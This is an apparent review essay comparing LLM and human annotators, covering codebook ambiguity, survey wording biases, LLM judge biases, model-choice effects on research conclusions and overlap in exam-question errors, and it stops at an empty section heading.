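They argue from a view in content analysis, the social-science method of sorting texts into categories, that a text's meaning depends partly on its reader, so some variation in human labels is unavoidable. A researcher could force agreement with a mechanical rule, such as counting how often "security" appears, but the rule would no longer capture the concept. Any codebook that does capture it will leave some texts open to dispute. If LLMs agree with people as often as people agree with each other, and the disagreements occur on the same texts, a researcher has no good reason to assume that the human label is right and the LLM is wrong.

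Some of the disputed texts fit this description. In one speech, the Maldives' representative warned that environmental damage was "seriously threatening the very survival of our people". It is unclear whether that makes climate change a security issue. The codebook listed threats to existence, made without reference to security institutions, as a borderline case, but gave no instruction about which label to choose. Two conscientious annotators could easily choose different labels. In the emotive-language task, annotators had to decide whether a minister's routine thanks to a colleague for an effective campaign counted as an emotional appeal.

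Further support comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who tried to predict disagreement from six features of the texts: length, rare words, hedging, unclear pronouns, negation, and defects such as typos. Longer texts divided people more, but no other feature reliably predicted disagreement among people, and none predicted it among LLMs. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that ambiguity depends on how a passage relates to a particular rule. The Maldives speech, for example, is clear enough, but it's hard to classify because of where the codebook draws the line.

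Disagreement about a text does not prove that both labels are defensible. People also disagree when a text has a definite answer that takes effort to find. An annotator may overlook one sentence in a long memo or forget an exception in the rules. Agreement rates cannot separate these mistakes from real ambiguity, so someone has to read the text alongside the codebook and decide whether a second label is reasonable.

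They did this themselves for 200 passages from the climate speeches, using a more detailed codebook, and judged 24 of them ambiguous. They then proposed reporting a range instead of forcing a label onto such texts. If 30 of 100 texts are clearly "yes", 50 are clearly "no" and 20 are ambiguous, the share of "yes" texts is between 30% and 50%. For larger collections, they use disagreement between LLMs to estimate how many texts are ambiguous, and correct the estimate using the sample that people have reviewed.

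They applied this method to a regression from one of the original studies, on which countries present climate change as a security issue. Different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. The choice of annotator can therefore change the conclusion even if nobody has made an error.

### Whom the models resemble

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also has limits. They did the human coding themselves, and they weren't specialists in most of the 14 topics. They had no training, practice round or discussion, all of which are standard in careful annotation projects, so their agreement probably understates what a trained team would achieve. But in three of the studies they compared their labels with the original annotators' labels, and they disagreed with those annotators no more than with each other.

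*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a study of how politicians claim credit for European Union summits, in which coders reached an α of 0.78 after several rounds of training and codebook revision. Independent coders who later applied the published codebook reached only about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many difficult cases in discussion and never written the answers down.

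An LLM that works from a codebook is in the same position as those outsiders. The "equivalence" that Nakamura and colleagues found is therefore between LLMs and attentive people who have only the written rules. A trained team could make quite different errors.

### What happens when someone rewrites the rules

If unclear rules cause people and LLMs to disagree, clearer rules should help both. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one of their hardest tasks, deciding whether advice to American presidents during Cold War crises concerned an adversary's politics or its military. After they revised the codebook, the three coders and 13 LLMs relabelled the same 100 texts.

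With the new codebook, agreement between the coders rose from an α of about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the smallest models, did worse, possibly because of the codebook's length. Instructions that help human coders can therefore make a weak LLM do worse.

The revised codebook mainly adds four worked examples, two political and two military. Nakamura and colleagues describe the revision as adding clearer definitions and more explicit rules, but the definition and rules are almost identical in the two versions they printed. The improvement may therefore come more from the examples than from clearer rules. The coders had also seen all 100 texts before, and one of them wrote the new codebook, so familiarity could account for some of their gain.

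The crowd workers provide a cleaner test because each saw only one version of the codebook, assigned at random. Their average G was 0.418 with the original codebook and 0.288 with the revised one. Their agreement with the three coders rose from 60% to 66%, but with only 10 workers in one group and 12 in the other, the increase could be due to chance. The revision does seem to have made people more consistent with each other, which supports the idea that the original instructions were part of the problem.

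To find faulty rules, Tai and Li had Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, label short reports from the BFRS dataset, then compared its labels with the original ones. For each common type of error, they read five to ten reports alongside the codebook and asked whether the model had broken a clear rule, the rule was unclear, or the original label was doubtful.

Some of Llama's apparent errors involved unclear coding rules. Of the reports that the original researchers had labelled "other", Llama gave 42% the same label and called another 30% assassinations. The codebook defined assassination as an attempt to kill a specific person, but a clarification extended the label to any body found with bullet wounds or signs of torture, so an unexplained killing could fit either category. Other apparent errors came from inconsistent reference labels. When security forces destroyed the houses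 of suspected militants, the researchers sometimes labelled near-identical reports as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on combatants.

Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, had trouble with the same boundary between "assassination" and "other". Tai and Li rewrote both entries so that an assassination required evidence that someone had singled out the victim. On new reports, this raised Llama's F1 score for "other" from 0.43 to 0.54, and Gemma's score rose by 0.05. (F1 combines the share of a model's "other" labels that are correct with the share of true "other" reports that it finds.)

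This is good evidence that one badly written rule can mislead two different models, but weaker evidence that it would mislead people. The original researchers had labelled those killings "other", so the unclear wording made the models' labels differ from theirs on these reports. Tai and Li didn't ask new human coders to use either version, which they say would be a stronger test.

Unclear wording can also affect two models differently. With the European Union codebook, Llama and Gemma both had difficulty distinguishing statements that claimed credit, shared it or merely described events. But a revision designed around Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that an LLM interprets a vague rule as a person would.

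*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes reference labels, which Nakamura and colleagues lacked. Two experts had spent six months developing a codebook with 30 labels for what tutors say to students, and had agreed on the correct label for thousands of remarks. He, Zhou and colleagues had six LLMs from different companies apply the earliest draft of the codebook, then ranked the labels by how much the models disagreed when using them.

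The models' combined answers had an F1 of 0.295 against the experts' answers on the ten labels the LLMs disagreed on most, and 0.660 on the ten they disagreed on least. Disagreement between LLMs was thus a sign that they were departing from what the experts meant, often in ways that were errors by the experts' standard.

The experts then labelled some disputed remarks and explained their reasoning, and an LLM used the explanations to rewrite the codebook. F1 on the most disputed labels rose to 0.568. When an LLM rewrote the codebook without help from the experts, F1 reached only 0.323. The experts apparently had the missing information, which the models couldn't infer from the texts.

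This complicates the claim that disagreement isn't error. A remark may look ambiguous to anyone who has only the draft codebook, while the people who designed the categories know where it belongs. Whether a label is wrong then depends on whether it is judged by the written rule or by the concept the researchers had in mind. The study covers only one project and two experts, so we can't infer from it how often disputes have a definite answer.

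### A formula for dividing up the errors

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how much of an LLM's error comes from the task and how much from the model. If the method worked, it would measure the mistakes that LLMs share with people.

Xu and colleagues used four education datasets whose labels form a scale. In one, annotators rate the grammar of language learners' sentences on a four-level scale. In another, they rate how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said, on a three-level scale. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 labelled 150 items from each dataset, and two graduate students labelled 40 of the same items per task, using the same instructions. Xu and colleagues counted answers one level away from the reference label as boundary errors and answers two or more levels away as conceptual errors.

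They assume that errors caused by an ambiguous task will recur in both people and LLMs. For each type of error, they then calculate

shared part = H × M / (H + M)

where H is the human error rate and M is the LLM's. Whatever remains of M is the model-only part. If people make boundary errors on 10% of items and an LLM makes them on 30%, the shared part is 0.10 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.075. The other 22.5 percentage points count as the model's own errors.

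The formula uses only the two error rates, not which items were wrong. Suppose a person and an LLM each get 20 of 100 items wrong. The formula gives a shared part of 0.10, or ten items, whether they failed on the same 20 items or on 40 different ones. Whenever the two error rates are equal, the formula counts half of the LLM's errors as shared.

Xu and colleagues' main evidence for the method is that the shared part stayed stable across models and prompts. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, but the shared part changed by less than 1%. Different prompting methods also left it largely unchanged. Xu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the formula isolates errors that come from the task itself, which a better model or prompt can't remove.

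Much of this stability could come from the arithmetic. Here is what the formula gives if people always err on 10% of items while the LLM improves:

| LLM error rate | Shared part | Model-only part |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the LLM's error rate falls from 30% to 20%, the shared part falls by less than one percentage point, and the model-only part accounts for 92% of the improvement. The formula gives this result regardless of which errors the better model fixed, even if it corrected only items that people also got wrong.

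A small change in M changes the shared part by (H / (H + M))² times as much. This factor is small when the LLM makes many more errors than people do, so the shared part looks stable. As the LLM's errors fall toward the human level, the factor grows and the shared part changes more. The bottom row of the table also shows that the shared part can't be a limit set by errors no model could avoid, because it shrinks to zero as the model becomes perfect.

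One of Xu and colleagues' results fits poorly with the division. On the task about teachers' replies, most human errors were boundary errors, and giving the LLM 200 more labelled examples improved its accuracy substantially. They suggest that such examples can clarify where one level ends and the next begins. If so, the examples made the task less ambiguous, but the formula attributes nearly all of the gain to the model.

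Some of their other findings don't rely on the formula. The two students ranked the tasks by how hard they found it to tell the levels apart, and the rankings matched the kinds of errors they had made. LLMs tended to be less accurate on tasks where people made more conceptual errors. Both results suggest that some tasks are hard for people and LLMs alike. With only four tasks, though, the second result could easily be a coincidence.

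The students labelled items that the LLMs had also labelled, so Xu and colleagues could have counted the shared errors directly and checked whether a student and an LLM erred in the same direction, for instance by both answering 3 when the reference rating was 2. But with 40 items per task, a student who is right 80% of the time makes eight errors, so a convincing comparison would need many more items.

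## Wording and presentation effects known from human respondents

Unclear rules can confuse both people and LLMs. People's answers also shift when a question's wording or layout changes but its meaning stays the same, as survey researchers have documented for decades. If LLM answers shifted the same way, an LLM could reproduce the systematic errors that a badly designed form causes.

### Five survey effects on nine models

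Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and changed them in five ways known to affect people:

- Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a suggestion. The researchers turned a choice between "more united" and "more divided" into a question that began "Wouldn't you agree" that the country is more united.
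- Allow/forbid asymmetry means that people are more willing to say something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden.
- Option order matters because people tend to favour answers near the top of a written list. The researchers reversed the list.
- Opinion floating happens when a scale gains a "don't know" option, which draws people without an opinion away from the middle.
- Removing the middle option pushes people towards the mild answers on either side of it.

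As a control, they also added three kinds of misspelling, which should not change anyone's answer.

They sampled 50 answers from each model to each version of a question, then measured how much the percentage choosing the relevant answer changed between versions. If a model chose "more united" 20 times out of 50 in one version and "yes" 25 times in the other, the acquiescence shift was +10 percentage points. They averaged the shifts over all the questions for each effect and tested whether the average differed from zero. A human-like model would show significant positive shifts for the five effects and no significant shift for the misspellings.

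| Model | Acquiescence | Allow/forbid | Option order | "Don't know" added | Middle removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.9 | −60.4 | 24.9 | 4.3 | (1.1) |
| Llama 2 13B | −11.9 | −55.1 | 45.8 | 4.1 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.3 | −42.2 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | (1.1) | (−7.1) | −9.8 | (−1.3) | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | (1.9) | (−7.3) | −9.3 | (−0.2) | 21.3 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 11.1 | (4.0) | (−0.5) | 1.6 | 26.5 |
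| Solar | 18.5 | (6.8) | −9.7 | 1.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 25.3 | (−2.7) | −11.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 6.5 | (8.6) | −11.1 | (0.1) | (2.0) |

Positive numbers are shifts in the human direction, and brackets mark shifts that were not statistically significant. No model matched people on all five effects. Llama 2 70B matched them on four but shifted 42 points in the opposite direction on allow/forbid wording.

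That large negative score may have little to do with the word "forbid". "Yes" was always option A, so a model that tends to pick A will answer yes both to allowing something and to forbidding it, which produces a negative score. All three base Llama 2 models showed the same pattern.

The chat versions of Llama 2, which were further trained on people's ratings of answers, were generally less sensitive than the base versions to changes in a question's wording, but more sensitive to misspellings. Where misspellings changed the answers of both versions, the chat version's answers shifted more in 23 of 29 comparisons, and its shifts were 81% larger on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model with a significant human-like allow/forbid effect. But on the acquiescence questions, scrambling letters inside words shifted its answers by 19 to 29 points, while the acquiescence wording shifted them by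 5.5 points.

Tjuatja and colleagues compared the models with trends from earlier studies instead of putting the altered questions to people. For the misspellings, they cited research on how people recognise words. The formula they printed for option order doesn't clearly give a positive number when a model favours early options, so that column deserves less weight. There were only 40 allow/forbid pairs, and some changed more than the wording. In one printed pair, the first version is about advertisers using facial recognition and the second is about employers.

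The models are also old, and the questions asked for opinions, which have no correct answers. Later studies have tested newer models, and some used labelling tasks.

### Effects that people and LLMs share

The clearest effect shared by humans and LLMs comes from telling annotators who wrote a text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 LLMs which of two passages better matched a literary style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. The French writer Raymond Queneau had written one passage and GPT-4 the other. Some participants saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

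| Author labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | LLMs that chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People and LLMs both favoured work attributed to a human. Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the LLMs' by 34.3. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models picked up a human bias against machine-made art during training. Replacing the people with LLMs here would reproduce the direction of the bias but make it look about two and a half times as large.

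Other authorship labels also influence LLMs. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that LLM judges, which compare or grade answers, most favoured responses attributed to an expert, followed by those attributed to an unspecified human, an LLM and an unknown source. Swapping the "expert" and "unknown" labels shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first response by 18 percentage points. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the labels, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

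*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, compared human and LLM judges. According to Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff's summary in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), fake references and rich formatting swayed both. If so, humans and LLMs share these two effects, at least for the models of 2024.

The effect of references may have reversed since then. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to one of two answers and tested seven LLM judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text and are mostly adapted LLMs. A citation tended to make the decision models less likely to choose an answer. The typical one chose the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation, 81% when the worse answer had one, and 41% when the better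 answer had one.

The LLM judges from 2026 were also biased when the citation was on the better answer, and they reacted to citations at least as strongly as the 2024 models did. Because the citations were fake and some were implausible, distrusting them may have been reasonable. Lukassen and colleagues had no human judges, so we don't know whether people would have reacted the same way. But the change means we can't assume that a match between people and the 2024 models holds for later models.

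### Effects that LLMs lack or reverse

Acquiescence is well established in people, with an effect of around 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for it in five LLMs that labelled legal texts in English, German and Polish. Braun thought that the phrase "wouldn't you agree" had made earlier results hard to interpret, because it isn't always clear whether "yes" to such a question means agreement. Braun therefore asked for the same label in several ways, such as asking whether a contract clause was valid or void, whether it was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

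If LLMs had a human-like bias, they should have called more clauses valid when asked whether they agreed. On the English tasks, all five models instead gave the equivalent of "valid" less often. The results for German and Polish had no consistent pattern.

GPT-4o's counts don't seem to support Braun's conclusion that LLMs are biased towards the word "no" in English, whatever it means. When GPT-4o saw both options, it chose the first ("valid", in this example) for 2,129 texts and the second for 1,265. When asked whether it disagreed, it answered "no" 1,476 times. Braun compares this with the 1,265 and finds an increase. But "no, I don't disagree" means "valid", so the 1,476 should be compared with the 2,129, which shows a decrease.

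The other four models also leaned towards rejecting the statement, whichever word that required. Part of the difference could also come from the two-option version, which always listed "valid" first and may have inflated that answer. Under either explanation, the models did not have the human tendency to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some current models strongly inclined to answer "yes" and others "no".

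Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven LLMs label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, and compared the results with 44,900 earlier human ratings of the same tweets. Asking for both labels together, rather than separately, lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the share that the LLMs called offensive by an average of 2.7 points.

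The models differed widely around that average. When the question about offensive language came first, GPT-4o-mini's share rose by 6.8 points and the newer GPT-5.4's rose by 0.2. Someone who tested a labelling form on GPT-4o-mini would expect the combined question to produce more "offensive" labels, but with people it produces fewer. If they tested the form on GPT-5.4, they would probably miss the effect.

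### Effects that appear mainly in LLMs

The best-known example is favoring an answer because of its position. Lukassen and colleagues measured this by swapping the order of the two answers and counting how many verdicts changed, then subtracting the number that changed when they repeated the same prompt. Swapping changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per hundred than repeating did for the two models from 2024, and at most 6 more for the five from 2026.

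Position bias has nearly disappeared from recent LLM judges when they compare two answers, but it could return when developers adapt an LLM for another use. All eight decision models had a position bias despite instructions to ignore the order, and in one of them it reached 24 verdicts per hundred.

People show order effects too, so models often differ from them in the size of the effect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing a response scale moved Phi-3-mini's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and describes the effects in human surveys as generally modest. Phi-3-mini is a small model, which may explain why its effect was so large.

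Order also affects LLM annotation. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), three OpenAI models changed some labels when the order of two business descriptions was reversed. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found that when LLMs rated the relevance of several documents in one batch, earlier documents influenced the scores of later ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more affected than two Llama 2 models. Neither result shows whether people would have been affected as much on the same texts.

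*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) included human respondents as well as models. The order of two questions about affordable housing, one about a nearby site and one about a distant site, shifted the estimates for four open-weight models but had no detectable effect on the human estimate. This doesn't prove that the models were more sensitive to question order, because the human estimate was too uncertain to rule out a shift as large as those of two of the models, and the researchers didn't test the difference directly.

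A larger gap appears in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, where Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 people and several LLMs score image descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description contained one error, such as the wrong colour of clothing. Annotators compared it either with the image or with a correct written description. Replacing the image with text changed people's average score by at most about six points for any type of error, but raised GPT-4o's scores by 28 to 34 points.

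The LLM was much more lenient when it saw only text, although the mistakes were the same. People also scored descriptions with the wrong colour 16 points lower than those with the wrong age, while GPT-4o scored the two almost the same. The experiment used only eight images, but the difference between 6 points and about 30 is hard to dismiss.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, also found effects that are hard to explain as ordinary human conformity. They added notes about earlier reviewers' opinions to answers without changing the answers. A note that most reviewers had disliked an answer lowered the score Llama-3.1-8B gave it by an average of 1.56 points on a ten-point scale. A note that most reviewers had liked it also lowered the score, by about half a point, whereas someone who followed the majority would have raised it. Xu and colleagues didn't test the notes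 on people, so this effect may be specific to models, but their study can't confirm that.

### How much the choice of model and prompt matters

LLMs react differently to the same change, so the errors in an LLM-labelled dataset depend on the model and setup. Reiter and colleagues tried 12 reasonable designs for their labelling task. They varied whether the model gave both labels together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. They used kappa to measure agreement between the labels.

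The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same model and design, 0.76 when the design changed, and 0.54 between the labels and the human majority. An LLM can therefore look very reliable in repeated runs even though a small change in the setup would alter many of its labels.

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design. Showing six tweets at once raised the share for three models and lowered it for four, so a correction that works for one model may make another's labels worse.

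People's labels also depended on the design, but less than the LLMs' labels did. Across five versions of the human form, the standard deviation was 3.3 percentage points for the share of tweets labelled offensive and 2.7 for the share labelled hate speech. Across the six LLM designs that didn't ask for confidence, the figures were 4.6 and 5.1. The human and LLM versions weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that varying an LLM's setup would not realistically show how much human labels vary.

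In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how such choices affect research conclusions. They collected 13 million labels from 18 LLMs on 37 social science tasks, then used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached using the reference labels.

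The most capable models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. A researcher who deliberately chose among the models and a handful of rephrased prompts could reach wrong conclusions far more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive, and for 68.3% of the real effects, at least one reversed the direction.

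Yet prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could explain, compared with 8% for the model's accuracy and 21% for the task. The two findings are compatible because rephrasing a prompt can alter enough labels to change a particular result, even though no style of prompt was reliably safer. This is especially true of results close to the threshold for statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%.

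They also found no correlation between how well people agreed on a task and the risk that LLM labels would lead to a wrong conclusion. This is compatible with the evidence that LLMs and people disagree about the same texts, because a conclusion depends on whether errors fall evenly across the groups a researcher compares, as in the simulated antibiotic study. Agreement between people doesn't show whether they do, so even a task that people find easy needs a check against human labels. With 100 human labels and no LLM labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers combined human and LLM labels without a statistical correction.

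## Wrong answers on questions with a known answer

When coders and LLMs disagree about whether a speech is emotive, it can be impossible to say who is wrong. Exam questions mostly avoid this problem. A question about photosynthesis has a correct answer that doesn't depend on a codebook. If it has four options, researchers can check which of the three wrong ones each person and each LLM chose. A text in a labelled dataset may have only three annotators, but 50 or more students may have answered the same exam question, which is enough to show which wrong option people choose most often.

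Answering exam questions differs from labelling data, though. Annotators apply the same few labels to every item, and many of their errors come from misreading a rule or losing concentration. Students choose between options written for each question, often to catch a particular misconception, and they often err because they don't know something. Exams are therefore a good way to test whether LLMs share people's misconceptions, but they reveal little about whether LLMs make the same slips as annotators.

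### Students' most common wrong answers

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option questions in six areas, including mathematics, biology and reading comprehension. At least 50 students had answered each question, and more than 5% of them had got it wrong. The average error rate per question was 39.5%. They tested Llama and Qwen models ranging in size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

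They measured the models' preferences in two ways. In the letter method, they gave the model the question with all four options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. In the text method, they gave the model only the question and calculated the probability it assigned to the wording of each option.

For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the probabilities of the wrong options correlated with the shares of students who chose them. The correlations were 0.28 to 0.37 with the letter method and 0.13 to 0.18 with the text method. Liu and colleagues then counted how often a model that got a question wrong chose the students' most common wrong answer. Guessing at random among three wrong options would match that answer 33% of the time.

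| Model | Wrong answers (letter method) | Chose students' top wrong option (letter method) | Chose it (text method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama 1B | 1,887 | 49.2% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 794 | 56.5% | 41.3% |
| Llama 70B | 747 | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 435 | 59.3% | 42.6% |

Every model matched students more often than chance, and within each family the largest model matched them somewhat more often than the smallest. However, with the letter method, Qwen 7B matched students more often than the larger Llama 70B.

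Students who answer wrongly don't all choose the most common wrong option either, so a match of 59% should be compared with how often they do. Liu and colleagues don't report that rate, but it can be estimated from their "alignment score", which gives a model full credit for choosing the most popular wrong option and proportionally less for the others. The scores imply that the second most popular wrong option attracted about two-thirds as many students as the first, and the third about a fifth. A student who got a typical question wrong would then have chosen the most popular wrong option about 54% of the time (1 / (1 + 0.66 + 0.2)). That is in the middle of the models' range with the letter method, so by this rough estimate an LLM's wrong answer is about as typical as a student's.

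The text method gives much weaker matches. Liu and colleagues suggest that the letter method is closer to what students do, because it lets the model compare the options. But LLMs can favour particular letters, and the researchers don't describe shuffling the options. If students also favour some positions, part of the match may come from position preferences rather than misconceptions.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) did rotate the options in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, and reached a less favourable conclusion. They gave 18 models 549 questions from a national assessment of American schoolchildren and 504 reading questions for learners of English. They adjusted each model's confidence to fit the students' answers as closely as possible, then compared it with a crude baseline in which all wrong options were equally likely to be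 chosen. Only a few very large models beat the baseline, and only on the easiest set of reading questions for English learners.

The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues counted only the questions that a model got wrong, whereas Säuberli and colleagues also included those it got right. When a large model answers correctly, it gives almost all its probability to the correct answer, so its output is little help in predicting which wrong answers students choose. LLMs' mistakes may resemble students', but strong models make too few to reproduce most student mistakes. Qwen 72B got 14% of Liu and colleagues' questions wrong, about a third of the students' average error rate.

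Telling an LLM to act like a weaker student doesn't reliably make it reproduce real students' mistakes. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports that LLMs playing students of different abilities predicted the difficulty of mathematics questions well. But the simulated students' most popular wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31 to 47% of questions, modestly above chance.

### Small changes that mislead people and LLMs

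Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found closer similarities between people and LLMs on questions about everyday situations. They tested 142 people and 46 LLMs on 433 short scenarios they had written. Each scenario had a blank and two possible answers, so a person and an LLM that both answered incorrectly made the same mistake. In one scenario, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali.

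Turning around doesn't change where something is, whether it's a distant city like Chicago or a nearby painting. Yet people were right 64% of the time about distant places and 58% about nearby objects, and the LLMs also tended to do worse with nearby objects. In a follow-up, some questions differed by only one word. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder. When "stew" replaced "coffee", fewer than 1% said the stew would. Across these follow-up questions, the accuracy of Gemma 4 12B, a Google model, correlated with people's at 0.40.

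The researchers grouped the original questions into 11 categories, each with two formats. Across the 22 combinations, Gemma 4 12B's performance correlated with people's at 0.89. There is reason for some caution about that figure, because Gemma fitted the human data best of the models, and averages hide differences between individual questions.

When Studdiford and Lupyan showed a second group some questions again, participants tended to repeat their errors, and some wrote justifications for them, so they weren't just guessing. To find out why Gemma's answers resembled people's, the researchers switched off components of the model that responded to the particular objects in a scenario, such as a painting or a mountain. This reduced the match with people much more than switching off components that responded to relations such as "north of". This result supports the idea that LLMs share some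 human mistakes because they have learned similar associations.

Some of these answers may not be mistakes, however. A reader might reasonably assume that a story mentions the stove because Ali is using it to heat the stew. When almost nobody chooses the official answer, people have probably understood the scenario differently from how it was intended. One printed example also appears to have the wrong answer marked as correct. A box is east of Ali, Ali turns around, and the marked answer is that the box is now west of Ali. The error may be only in the printed example, but if the scoring used the same answer, people and LLMs that answered correctly would have been marked as making the same mistake.

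The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, compared with 71% for people, and both models avoided many of the mistakes people made.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, found a looser resemblance between human and model errors on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They had an LLM edit a program for the correct rule to reproduce the wrong grids that people and models gave, which worked for about half of the errors they considered in each group. These programs suggest that both people and models adopt rules that are too simple or fit only some of the examples.

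That is evidence that people and models make similar kinds of error, but it doesn't show that they give the same wrong grid on the same puzzle. The method also finds only errors a few edits away from the correct rule. People and models could differ more in the half it couldn't explain.

### Opposite strengths

In other tests, people and LLMs have trouble with quite different questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 544 elementary questions that leading models still sometimes get wrong. Some involve counting mugs in a photograph, others reordering a string of letters. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate questions using only pen and paper, and the researchers compared their accuracy with that of 18 models on the questions that made it into the benchmark.

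People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%, compared with 98% for the models) and most accurate on visual ones (84%, compared with 83%). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so categories that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people and among the hardest tasks for the models.

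Even on questions with a known answer, some human and model errors look similar. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. In about 8% of their wrong answers, the models similarly accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed.

### How the choice of questions shapes the result

The questions in the two studies were selected in ways that favour opposite conclusions. Suppose a person and an LLM each get 20% of 1,000 questions wrong, independently of each other. On average, both will be wrong on 40 questions and the LLM alone on 160. If a researcher keeps only the questions that the LLM gets wrong and the person gets right, those 160 remain, and the two appear to have no errors in common.

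Kelly and colleagues used a milder version of this filter. They kept a candidate question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and the failure would seem absurd to a person. Later they dropped questions that fewer than three of the four people had solved.

The first filter could also help explain the reversed order of difficulty. A simple photograph may be enough to make a model fail, while a mathematical question may need a long, fiddly procedure that people also get wrong. Mathematical candidates would then be harder for people than visual ones. The people and the 18 models also answered different sets of questions, so Kelly and colleagues compare only the order of the categories. But the five models used for filtering showed the same order on all 315 candidates, so the difference between the sets can't fully explain the reversal.

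Among the final questions, those that all four people solved were no easier for the models (89% accuracy) than those that only three solved (93%). This is weak evidence that difficulty for people and difficulty for models are unrelated, because the second filter had already removed the questions that people found hardest.

Studdiford and Lupyan's questions favour finding a resemblance between LLMs' mistakes and people's. They deliberately included scenarios in which a familiar association points to the wrong answer, such as a stove that isn't heating the food. People and LLMs have both learned that stoves heat food, so these questions concentrate on mistakes they are likely to share. They also paired categories in which an action has its usual effect with categories in which it doesn't. People and LLMs that rely on the usual effect will do well on the first kind and badly on the second, which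 raises the correlation between their category averages. All the scenarios are in words, which leaves out the visual tasks on which LLMs and people differ most.

Neither set of questions is a random sample of anything annotators label. Measuring how closely an LLM's errors match people's on a particular dataset would require a random sample of its items.

### Do LLMs resemble each other more than people?

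Different LLMs often give the same wrong answers. In an early demonstration, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro. For each pair of models, Bradley took the questions both got wrong and checked whether they chose the same wrong option more often than random guessing would produce. Every pair did. The least similar pair was about 3 standard deviations above chance, and the median pair was about 13 above.

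Bradley also found one question on which all 37 models chose the same option marked wrong, and six on which 36 did. In six of these seven cases, the test was at fault because the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues also examined 349 models' answers to questions that mostly had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models that shared neither.

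### CAPA and the trend towards similar mistakes

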